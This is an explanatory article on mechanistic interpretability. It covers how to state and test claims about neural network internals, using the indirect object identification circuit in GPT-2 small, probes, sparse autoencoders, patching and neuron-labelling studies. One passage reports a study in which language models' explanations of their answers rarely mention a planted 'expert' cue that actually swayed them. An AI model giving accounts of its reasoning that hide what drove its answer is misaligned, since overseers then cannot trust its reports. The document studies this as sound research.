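# Mechanistic interpretability: what counts as evidence that an interpretation is wrong

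## What an interpretation of a neural network claims

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by describing the parts and computations inside it. Developers design the training process that sets the network's millions or billions of numerical parameters, but nobody writes down the procedure those parameters carry out, so researchers have to work it out from the finished network. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions.

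An interpretation is a claim about what a part of a network represents or computes. Some interpretations describe a single neuron ("this neuron responds to the colour blue"), and others describe an algorithm that runs across dozens of parts. Either kind can sound convincing but be false, hold for only some inputs, or be one of several accounts that fit the same observations equally well. Judging an interpretation takes some knowledge of the network's parts and the tools used to study them.

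### The parts of a small transformer

Transformers are the architecture behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers.

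The layers communicate through what researchers call the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing of its own: each layer reads from the sum, computes something and adds the result. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

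$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token and its position, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two halves of layer $k$. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

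Because the residual stream is a sum, an analyst can remove or replace one term and see how this affects the prediction. But each layer computes its output from the earlier terms, so removing an early term also changes the later ones.

The attention half of a layer consists of attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, 144 in total. A head moves information from one token's position to another's. At each position, it computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. The better the match, the more weight the key's position gets, and the more the head "attends to" it. The head then takes a third vector, the value, from each of these positions in proportion to its weight, and adds a transformed version of their sum to the stream at the query's position. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads from is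 completely separable from what it reads and how it writes it. A claim about a head therefore has two parts, and a picture of which tokens the head attends to supports only the part about where it reads from.

The other half of a layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It is made of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function and writes the result back along its own direction. That result is the neuron's activation. "Activation" also means the number, or vector of numbers, that any part of the network produces on a given input.

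Early researchers hoped to interpret networks one neuron at a time, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This may be because networks store more features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis), where a feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent. Researchers now often look for features as directions in activation space, which are particular combinations of many activations.

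### Four tools

A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. If a probe can accurately predict from the sixth layer's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense, those activations carry that information. This doesn't show whether the network uses it.

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for features without specifying a list of properties in advance. It is a two-layer network that learns to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. A person or a language model then reads the inputs on which a direction is most active and gives it a label. The label is the interpretation, and training the autoencoder does not check whether it is correct.

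Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. If the network then fails at a task, the component mattered to that task, at least under that kind of removal.

Activation patching replaces a model's activation on one input with the corresponding activation from another and measures the change in output. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying an activation from the Italy prompt into the France prompt moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information that differs between the prompts. The experiment cannot locate information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

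Probes and sparse autoencoders identify correlations. Ablation and patching change the computation, so they can support causal claims, but they may put the network into a state it never reaches in ordinary use.

### The running example: who gets the drink

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the expected next word, "Mary", is the indirect object. John, the subject, appears twice. The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items.

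They measured success mainly by the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. But these measures compare only two names. The average probability of the right name was 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model, reports an accuracy of roughly 80% on the task. Even the claim that the model can do the task depends on the scoring and the prompts.

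The interpretation is an algorithm that finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. Wang and colleagues assigned these steps to a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they considered responsible for the behaviour. The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes (28 heads according to the abstract of the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild*) and uses 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position.

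| Class of head | Where it acts | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous Token Heads | word after the first "John" | copy information about "John" onto the word that follows it |
| Induction Heads | second "John" | attend to the word after the first "John" and so supply the same signal by another route |
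| S-Inhibition Heads | last word | attend to the second "John" and lower the Name Mover Heads' attention to both occurrences |
| Name Mover Heads | last word | attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | last word | push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | last word | take over the copying if an experimenter knocks out the Name Mover Heads |

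Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a variant of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen paths to later parts of the network. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name stood out as the answer. Three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers mattered most for predicting "Mary", and the team called them Name Mover Heads.

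Three separate observations support the label "Name Mover". On average, the heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object. The more they attended to a name, the more strongly they wrote in the direction of that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). The researchers also passed the residual stream at a name's position through the matrices that determine what each head writes, as if the head were attending only to that name. The same name was among the top five predictions in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers tested the four S-Inhibition Heads differently, by patching all four together. This made the Name Mover Heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

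Other labels in the table have less evidence behind them. Wang and colleagues tested the Duplicate Token Heads on sequences of random tokens and found that these heads attend strongly to an earlier copy of the current token. They did not examine the heads' weights to see whether the heads detect duplicates as such or copy information about position, and they list both checks as omitted for lack of time. They also did not investigate how the Induction Heads supply a signal about position, which such heads were not known to do. The circuit excludes the MLPs, and the main experiments never intervened on them, although knocking out every MLP after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task.

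The paper reports all of this openly, but a one-sentence summary of the circuit leaves it out, which makes the seven roles look equally well established.

### Why such claims go wrong easily

A researcher who looks through enough parts of a network will find some that match a familiar concept by chance, and there are many parts to look through. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and the number of possible directions in the stream is unlimited. Sharkey and colleagues note that reading the inputs that most activate a direction often yields a plausible explanation, even for an arbitrary direction.

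Selection makes this worse. Analysts usually read the inputs with the strongest activations, which are poor evidence about the weaker and more common responses. Researchers also select the tasks. Wang and colleagues chose theirs partly because it can be solved by an algorithm that people can understand. Sharkey and colleagues call this kind of selection "streetlight interpretability" and warn that it gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be to interpret. They add that published papers rarely show the rounds of guessing and testing that came before the final description. Readers therefore usually cannot tell how many earlier descriptions failed.

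Fluent explanations are very easy to produce. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer from GPT-5, one of OpenAI's language models, that describes the IOI circuit with head classes, layer numbers and a step-by-step account. The answer credits the discovery to Anthropic, but Wang and most of his co-authors worked at Redwood Research. Much of the rest agrees with the published circuit, as expected for a well-known result. The wrong sentence is as fluent as the right ones, so readers can't use fluency to tell them apart.

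In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that interpretability research relied too heavily on intuition, especially about pictures. They warned that a vivid graphic gives a feeling of comprehension whether or not it represents the network faithfully. Visual inspection also invites cherry-picking, and researchers can see in an image what they already believed. The many small choices they make about data and analysis can also bias a result unintentionally.

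One of Leavitt and Morcos's cases is a well-known neuron in a text-predicting network, which Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 to track sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it in 2019 and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well as before. The neuron may well have tracked sentiment, but it was a mistake to conclude that the network relied on it to do so. Leavitt and Morcos were cautious about this evidence too, because removing one neuron from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed such neurons to learn. They had therefore penalised networks during training for having neurons that respond selectively to one class of input. The networks largely did without that selectivity, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance.

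Leavitt and Morcos regarded intuition as the indispensable first step. They advised researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels, and to turn the intuition into a hypothesis that an experiment could falsify. A claim like "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" fails that standard, because nobody can say what it would mean for them not to be the foundation.

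In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues found that researchers still commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. They write that it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one, and that different methods have produced different interpretations of the same phenomenon. Their criterion is that a good hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. The field lacks a routine for applying this criterion, and they attribute much of the past neglect of validation to the time and mental effort it takes. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still warned that mechanistic explanations may be incomplete or non-causal, and cited recent calls for claims that others can falsify and reproduce.

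### Epistemic humility

Epistemic humility about such claims means matching confidence to the tests each claim has passed, which is compatible with making strong claims. The claim that the Name Mover Heads copy names could have failed on the attention weights, the correlation or the copying test. It passed all three, so it can be stated without hedging for sentences like those in the templates. The claim that the Duplicate Token Heads detect duplicates in general has passed one partial check, so it is a reasonable guess.

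A refutation is also a claim that needs evidence. For example, seeing no change in the output after ablating an attention head isn't enough to show that the head does nothing. A different kind of ablation might have changed the output, or another head might have compensated for the missing one. Once experiments have ruled out these possibilities, researchers can state the refutation as strongly as the evidence allows.

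## Stating the claim so that a result could refute it

An experiment can refute a claim only if the claim rules out some result. "This head moves names" rules out very little until its author says which names, in which sentences, and how large an effect would count. Researchers also use similar words for claims of very different strength, so a reader has to work out which one the author means before judging whether the evidence supports it.

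### Five claims of increasing strength

| Claim | What would refute it | Evidence often wrongly offered for it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations carry information about a property | A probe of the stated kind does no better than guessing on new inputs where the property varies independently of whatever usually accompanies it | High accuracy on inputs where the property always comes with something else, such as sentence length |
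| The network uses the information | Changing the information in the activations, and nothing else, leaves the output as it was | High probe accuracy |
| A component has a named role | The component has the same effect when the named property is absent or different | A picture of what the component attends to, or damage to the output after ablation |
| A circuit implements an algorithm | Changing an intermediate value does not change the later steps as the algorithm predicts | The circuit and the full network give the same outputs |
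| This is the whole mechanism | The behaviour survives the circuit's removal, or a different circuit reproduces it equally well | Patching the circuit changes the behaviour |

If a probe fails to find some information in a network, its failure is evidence only that the information isn't stored in a form the probe can read. A linear classifier may miss what a network stores non-linearly, so a careful claim would be that the information is "linearly decodable from layer 6". A positive result can also mislead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that researchers label "honesty" because it lines up with honest examples. If the honest examples are also more formal, "formality" fits the data equally well, and researchers need examples that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest, to distinguish between the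 two labels.

For the second claim, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a demanding standard for the word "represents". The activations must correlate with the property, removing the information must make the network worse at its task, and an analyst must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. If some activations represent the past tense, patching them from a past-tense sentence into a present-tense one should make the network more likely to treat the present-tense sentence as past. If this never happens, the claim is wrong, even if the probe is accurate.

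Matching outputs cannot establish the fourth claim, because different algorithms can give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness, and use "explanatory faithfulness" only when an account's intermediate steps also match the network's. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads are supposed to lower the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John". If an experimenter changed the S-Inhibition signal and the attention to "John" stayed the same, the result would refute the published algorithm, even if the circuit still completed every sentence correctly.

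The fifth claim adds that nothing else in the model performs the same function. In GPT-2 small, the Backup Name Mover Heads refute a weaker version, that only the Name Mover Heads can copy the name.

All five claims need a scope, meaning the inputs and networks they cover. Without one, the author can answer any counterexample by saying that the claim was never meant to cover it. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on a new kind of text. Either result refutes a claim about the model in general, but not a claim limited to the original inputs. A wider scope therefore makes a claim easier to refute, but also more useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include precision in the scope. They quote a maxim known as Dmitry's Koan, which says that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and extend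 it to include the metric that defines precision.

### Falsifiability and the kind of evidence a claim needs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi build refutability into their definition of the field. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions. It must be model-level, so it explains the network itself and not the surrounding software that samples text or calls tools. It must be ontic, so it refers to things that really exist inside the network. It must also be causal-mechanistic, tracing an unbroken chain from cause to effect, and falsifiable. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes falsifiability as the condition that explanations should yield testable predictions. An explanation that no result could contradict therefore falls outside the field, even if it is true.

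It is easy to state a claim that some result could refute. The claim that a head moves names and the claim that it marks the end of a clause both predict that removing the head will hurt performance on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Both claims are falsifiable, but the ablation doesn't distinguish between them, so a useful prediction must also be one that the rival explanations contradict.

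Joshi and colleagues offer a way to find such predictions using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions into three rungs. Associational questions are about whether two things occur together. Interventional questions are about what happens on average when someone changes one of them. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next rung.

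The worked example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. The experiment doesn't show whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, or whether it would work against a new jailbreak. The claim that a particular change would have stopped a particular successful attack is counterfactual, and it doesn't extend to other prompts without a further account of how the model's parts depend on each other.

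Evidence from the right rung may still not be enough. Several circuits can respond identically to every intervention a researcher has tried, in which case the evidence supports all of them and does not distinguish between them. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they used and the alternatives they have not ruled out. They are more cautious here than Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hold that each network has one ideal explanation for researchers to extract.

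Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often the wording of papers goes beyond the evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the rung of each claim's method with the rung its wording suggested. They counted "is decodable from" as associational, "mediates" as interventional, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as top-rung. By this measure, 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, or 47% after allowing for conventional uses of words. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, and circuit-discovery papers had the highest average, at 64%.

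These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, made the main annotations, and people checked 43 of the claims. When the team ran the same model again with a single fixed prompt, its rate was 41.9%. Seven language models agreed only moderately about what the claims asserted (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), below the threshold of 0.6 that the team had set in advance. The scoring also ignored hedges such as "may encode". The team ranks "encodes" inconsistently, on the top rung in the scoring guide but on the bottom one in the checklist for authors. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy. It supports the narrower conclusion that readers cannot infer the strength of the evidence from the verb.

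### Two studies that set their pass marks first

Most published claims have no stated point at which they would count as wrong. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical pass marks before analysing a small, 104,448-parameter transformer. The network reads sequences of three kinds of bracket and reports, among other things, how deeply they are nested. McCann wrote a specification that assigns a role to each part of the trained network, then tested it on that network and four others of the same design, trained from different random starting points ("seeds").

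| What the specification must match | Pass mark | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | average divergence between output probabilities below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | three pass, one has 0.00019 |
| Weights | largest mean squared error below 0.001 after alignment | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Effects of patching single components | correlation of predicted and measured effects above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
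| Losses from ablating single components | correlation of predicted and measured losses above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

On the original network, only the behavioural test could have failed, and the specification missed that test's target by a factor of 1.74. McCann reported the miss without relaxing the target and traced most of it to the network's soft boundaries between neighbouring depths. The specification passed the other three tests, but those passes are not evidence about the mechanism. McCann had built the specification from the original network's own weights, so the weights had to match. The two correlations were near 1 because McCann changed how each component's effect was predicted. The original plan used attribution patching, a quick approximation based on gradients, and its predictions correlated with the measurements at between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann replaced it with integrated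 gradients, which equal the measured effect by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding.

McCann says that these passes only check the software. They show that fixing a number in advance is not enough, because a researcher who can still change the predictor can make the test trivial to pass. The paper calls a change to the training penalty the project's only deviation from its plan, but the predictor, the source of the specification and the sample size also changed.

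A good way to check a pass mark is to apply it to something that should fail. McCann damaged the trained network by merging neighbouring depths in its output weights, and the behavioural divergence rose to 0.226, 977 times the intact network's divergence on the same samples. The behavioural pass mark can therefore detect at least this kind of wrong account.

The real failures were in the other four networks, which behaved almost identically to the first. Predictions about the first network's components did not hold for the components of the others. The last two rows of the table are the same measurement for these networks, because McCann calculated both in the same way. McCann attributes the failures to the networks computing the same function in different coordinates, as if someone had rotated the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed the activations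 of another worse than a constant average would, although about 98% of its features seemed to have a counterpart there. After McCann fitted a single rotation to one batch of activations, the reconstruction was almost as good as on the original network.

McCann arrived at this hypothesis after seeing the failures, so the networks that suggested it cannot test it severely. Nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, were a better test, and a rotation restored most of the reconstruction in those too. The original claim still failed, because even with the best alignment McCann found, the error in the weights was about 280 times the pass mark. The result also shows why "which networks" belongs in the scope, because an account of one network's components can be wrong about another network that behaves the same way.

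*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used pass marks to examine whether a language model's explanation of its own answer draws on whatever caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations attributed the answer to the cue in at most 1.8% of cases for three of the four models tested, and in 6.4% for the fourth. An explanation might still depend on the cue without naming it.

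To find out, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in activation space that recorded which option the expert had named. The experiment then erased the activations' component along that direction, or swapped in the value it would have had under a different cue, and measured how far the prediction of the explanation's next token moved. On this scale, 1 is the movement caused by actually changing the cue. The rules, fixed before the test data was opened, required three things:

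- The 95% interval for the cue direction's effect must exclude zero.
- A control direction that carries no information about the cue must produce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio.
- The interval for the control direction's own effect must lie between −0.10 and +0.10.

None of the three main models met these requirements. In Qwen3-1.7B, the direction accounted for 94% of the variation between cues on new questions, but erasing it had no detectable effect, so this experiment found no sign that the explanation used the information. In Qwen3-8B, the effects were around one ten-thousandth of the natural effect. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect, which exceeded that of a random direction of similar geometry in all three repetitions. A study with only this random control would have reported a success. But Eftekharizadeh had also fitted a direction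 by the same procedure after scrambling the cue labels, and this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, later met the requirements on one measure. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass and gave two reasons to doubt it. The cue edits and control edits had changed the activations by different amounts, and swapping the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion. Eftekharizadeh concluded that researchers should scramble the labels as well as try random directions, and should measure how large their edits actually are.

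A failed test in this study supports only the verdict "not established", because the explanation might use the cue through some other route. That rule is sensible for such an open-ended claim, but it means that no result in the study could refute the claim. The measured interval of −0.003 to +0.003 would have refuted a narrower claim, such as that erasing this direction in Qwen3-1.7B produces at least a tenth of the natural effect.

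### When the name claims more than the tests

The name given to a finding can add claims that nobody tested. Probes can decode the board position from Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Calling the decoded position a "world model" also suggests that the network updates it by the rules of the game and uses it to choose moves, and each of those claims needs its own test.

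"Global workspace" suggests even more, because the phrase comes from a theory of consciousness. In that theory, a privileged set of representations is available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most of the brain's processing stays automatic. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues applied the phrase to Anthropic's models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their main instrument, the Jacobian lens, measures each activation's causal effect on eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe the discovery in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) as a reportable part of the activations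 in a band of intermediate layers.

The lens selects representations by their effect on what the model writes, so the method partly guarantees that the model can report them. The riskier predictions are that the model also reasons with these representations and can use them flexibly, and that the rest of its processing is much less involved in reasoning and flexible use. One could state this without the name by saying that, in the models and tasks tested, changes to the selected representations affect reasoning more than equally large changes elsewhere. Finding that changes elsewhere had as much effect would refute the claim.

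The comparison with the brain is about function. MindBlog describes the claim as about something "functionally like" a workspace, which is weaker than the paper's title. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces "consciously accessible" as a term that neuroscientists and philosophers use for brain activity that people can describe, control and reason with. None of these abilities settles whether the model experiences anything, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the research, says the work shows neither that Claude has subjective experience nor that it lacks it. Global workspace theory also shaped the work from the start, and Dehaene and Naccache note that the paper changed partly in response to their queries. Readers therefore have reason to ask which tests the team had chosen before it settled on the name.

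### Rewriting "this head moves names"

Joshi and colleagues found verbs such as "moves" in circuit papers whose wording goes beyond their evidence. Saying that a head "moves" a name implies that it reads the name in one place, that it passes on the name itself and not just the name's position, and that the prediction depends on what it passes on. The following version of the claim tests the last two parts for head 9.9, one of the three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. The numerical thresholds are illustrative.

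The claim, with its scope, is that in GPT-2 small, the output of head 9.9 at the last word carries the identity of the indirect object to the prediction, on sentences made from Wang and colleagues' templates with names not used to find the head.

It predicts the result of a swap. Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and a donor sentence with "Anna" in place of "Mary". Run the model on the first sentence, but replace the head's output at the last word with its output from the donor. If the head carries the name, "Anna" should gain on "Mary". With $d$ as the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Mary", the effect is

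$$E = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{original}}}{d_{\text{donor}} - d_{\text{original}}}$$

so that 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as rewriting the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues' own patching showed that the head mattered, without testing whether it could deliver a different answer.

The 95% interval for the average of $E$ must lie entirely above 0.10. If the effect were spread evenly over the model's 144 heads, each would contribute about 0.007, so the threshold is about fourteen times an equal share. A control tests whether the head passes on only a position. Its donor is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which has the same answer but reverses the order of the first two names. Following Eftekharizadeh's rule, this swap must have less than half the effect of the swap to "Anna".

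An interval for $E$ that lies entirely below 0.10 refutes the claim. An interval that includes 0.10 leaves the claim undecided, and more sentences should be tested. If $E$ passes but the control's effect is more than half as large, the head matters to the prediction, but the experiment hasn't shown that it carries the name. Passing both tests would support the claim for these templates in this model, but would not show that the model needs the head, that the head does nothing else, or that it does the same in ordinary text.

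## Looking for inputs that break the label

To label a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature, researchers usually run a large collection of texts or images through the network, record the neuron's or feature's activation on each, and examine the ten or twenty inputs with the highest values. The label describes what those inputs have in common.

A label is also a prediction about all the inputs that nobody has read. The prediction is wrong if the neuron fires on inputs that the label doesn't cover, or doesn't fire on inputs that it does cover. The list of strongest examples may omit failures of the first kind, and it can't include any of the second kind, because every input on it made the neuron fire.

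### Precision and recall

Suppose a researcher reads the ten passages that activate a neuron most strongly, labels the neuron "the colour blue", and then tests the label on 1,000 new passages.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage mentions the colour blue | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Passage doesn't mention it | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The label predicts that the neuron will fire on the 100 passages that mention blue. Precision is the share of these predictions that come true, and recall is the share of all firings that the label predicted:

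$$\text{precision} = \frac{40}{40 + 60} = 0.40 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{40}{40 + 10} = 0.80$$

Some authors treat the label as a prediction about the neuron, while others treat the neuron as a detector of blue, which swaps the meanings of "precision" and "recall". Readers can tell which meaning a paper uses by checking whether it divides by the number of blue inputs or the number of inputs that activate the neuron.

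If the ten passages that activate the neuron most strongly all mention blue, the label looks perfect. To find the 60 passages where the neuron fails to fire, the researcher has to start from the label and collect passages about blue without looking at the activations. Finding the 10 firings that the label doesn't explain means reading passages on which the neuron fires only moderately.

Accuracy is a bad summary of such a table. The label is correct for 930 of 1,000 passages, or 93%, but predicting that the neuron never fires would be correct for 95%.

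Precision and recall also depend on what counts as firing. Suppose 20 of the passages activate the neuron strongly, and all 20 mention blue. If only strong activations count, recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 20%. A paper could then truthfully report that the label accounts for every strong activation, although the neuron responds strongly to only a fifth of the passages about blue.

### Labels that change with the dataset

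In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a label can depend on which texts the researcher searches. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google whose final layer represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They called each number a neuron, although it is a coordinate of the layer's output, not a neuron inside an MLP.

A researcher could have confidently labeled neuron 221 after seeing its top examples from any one of three datasets. Among 164,246 Quora questions, those that activated it most were about the meanings of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top examples described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

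Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the study's four datasets. Annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a unit's strongest examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 groups from neurons but in only 4 of the 29 groups of randomly selected sentences, so they weren't just imagining patterns. However, they also both found one in 27 of the 33 groups from random directions in the same space. A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that the network uses that particular neuron as a unit. Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also produce features that look interpretable.

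Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so a simple classifier can tell the datasets apart. Within one region, the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and so resemble each other. In another region, the sentences furthest along the same direction form a different cluster. The team also lists annotator error as a cause.

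Some patterns did carry over between datasets. The researchers looked for words that became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's direction. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they checked showed this pattern, and 7.4% showed it in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering passages.

Researchers need to read the top examples from each dataset separately, which is close to what Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, because pooling the texts would often hide one dataset's pattern. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between datasets. In the rest, every top example from one dataset had a weaker activation than every top example from the other, so a pooled top-ten list would show only the stronger dataset's pattern.

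In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL as part of an OpenAI project. They read each label as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts that refer to some concept and on no others, so they counted both missed texts and false activations as errors. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether each one carries its concept within the model's computation. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no causal effect. These results refute many of the labels, but a better method might have produced accurate ones for the same neurons.

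### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Interpretations larger than a label can fail in the same two ways. Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for example by keeping only the few directions along which its activations vary most. They then have to assume that what they learn about the simplified network is also true of the original.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, checked this assumption on small two-layer transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models seemed to follow a readable algorithm in which the first layer computes each position's nesting depth, and the second uses that depth to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket, which determines the kind of bracket that must close it.

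The researchers simplified the second layer by keeping only a few dimensions of the vectors that control its attention, which they chose using 1,000 training sequences. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures that had appeared in training. On new structures, the original model remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who used the simplified model to explain the original would have predicted mistakes that the original does not make.

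Another simplification had the opposite flaw and would have led researchers to overestimate the network. It made the second layer put all of its attention on the single best match instead of spreading it over several positions. The simplified model matched the original except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

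Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions, and the simplified versions were less faithful on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger for predictions that depend on using one feature precisely, such as bracket matching. A good match on new data like the training data is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, which are often why people want an explanation.

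### What newer automated labels can do

Newer methods produce labels that are easier to refute. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to break a neuron's description into parts, each stating a single falsifiable condition. It then groups parts with similar meanings and explains each group separately. For example, one neuron's description might divide into a group about causation and a group about the use of prepositions. Splitting the description this way allows each condition to be refuted on its own, while a vague label covering both groups can survive because half of it is right. Adding conditions also makes it easier to cover everything a neuron does, so each condition needs its own precision figure.

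Some systems generate many candidate labels and keep the one with the best automatic score. That score usually overstates how good the label is, because it is partly due to luck, so the label needs to be tested again on text that wasn't used to choose it.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report some of the strongest results so far. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba. AI agents experimented on its neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

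- A second model read a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token. The simulation repaired 73% of the restorable damage that ablating the neuron had caused.
- A model used the description to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

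The writing test is impressive because it starts from the label and goes beyond the original examples. A label based on a coincidence in those examples would probably fail. But a label that described only one of a neuron's two unrelated meanings could pass.

The 95% figure overstates how well the label works, because random text rarely resembles what the label describes. Suppose the predictions are right for 95% of the passages on which the neuron fires and 95% of those on which it doesn't, and the neuron fires on 1% of ordinary passages. Out of 10,000 ordinary passages, the description would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires, but it would also pick out 495 of the other 9,900, giving a precision of only 16%. Near misses, such as passages about Utah for a neuron labelled "Colorado", make a harder test.

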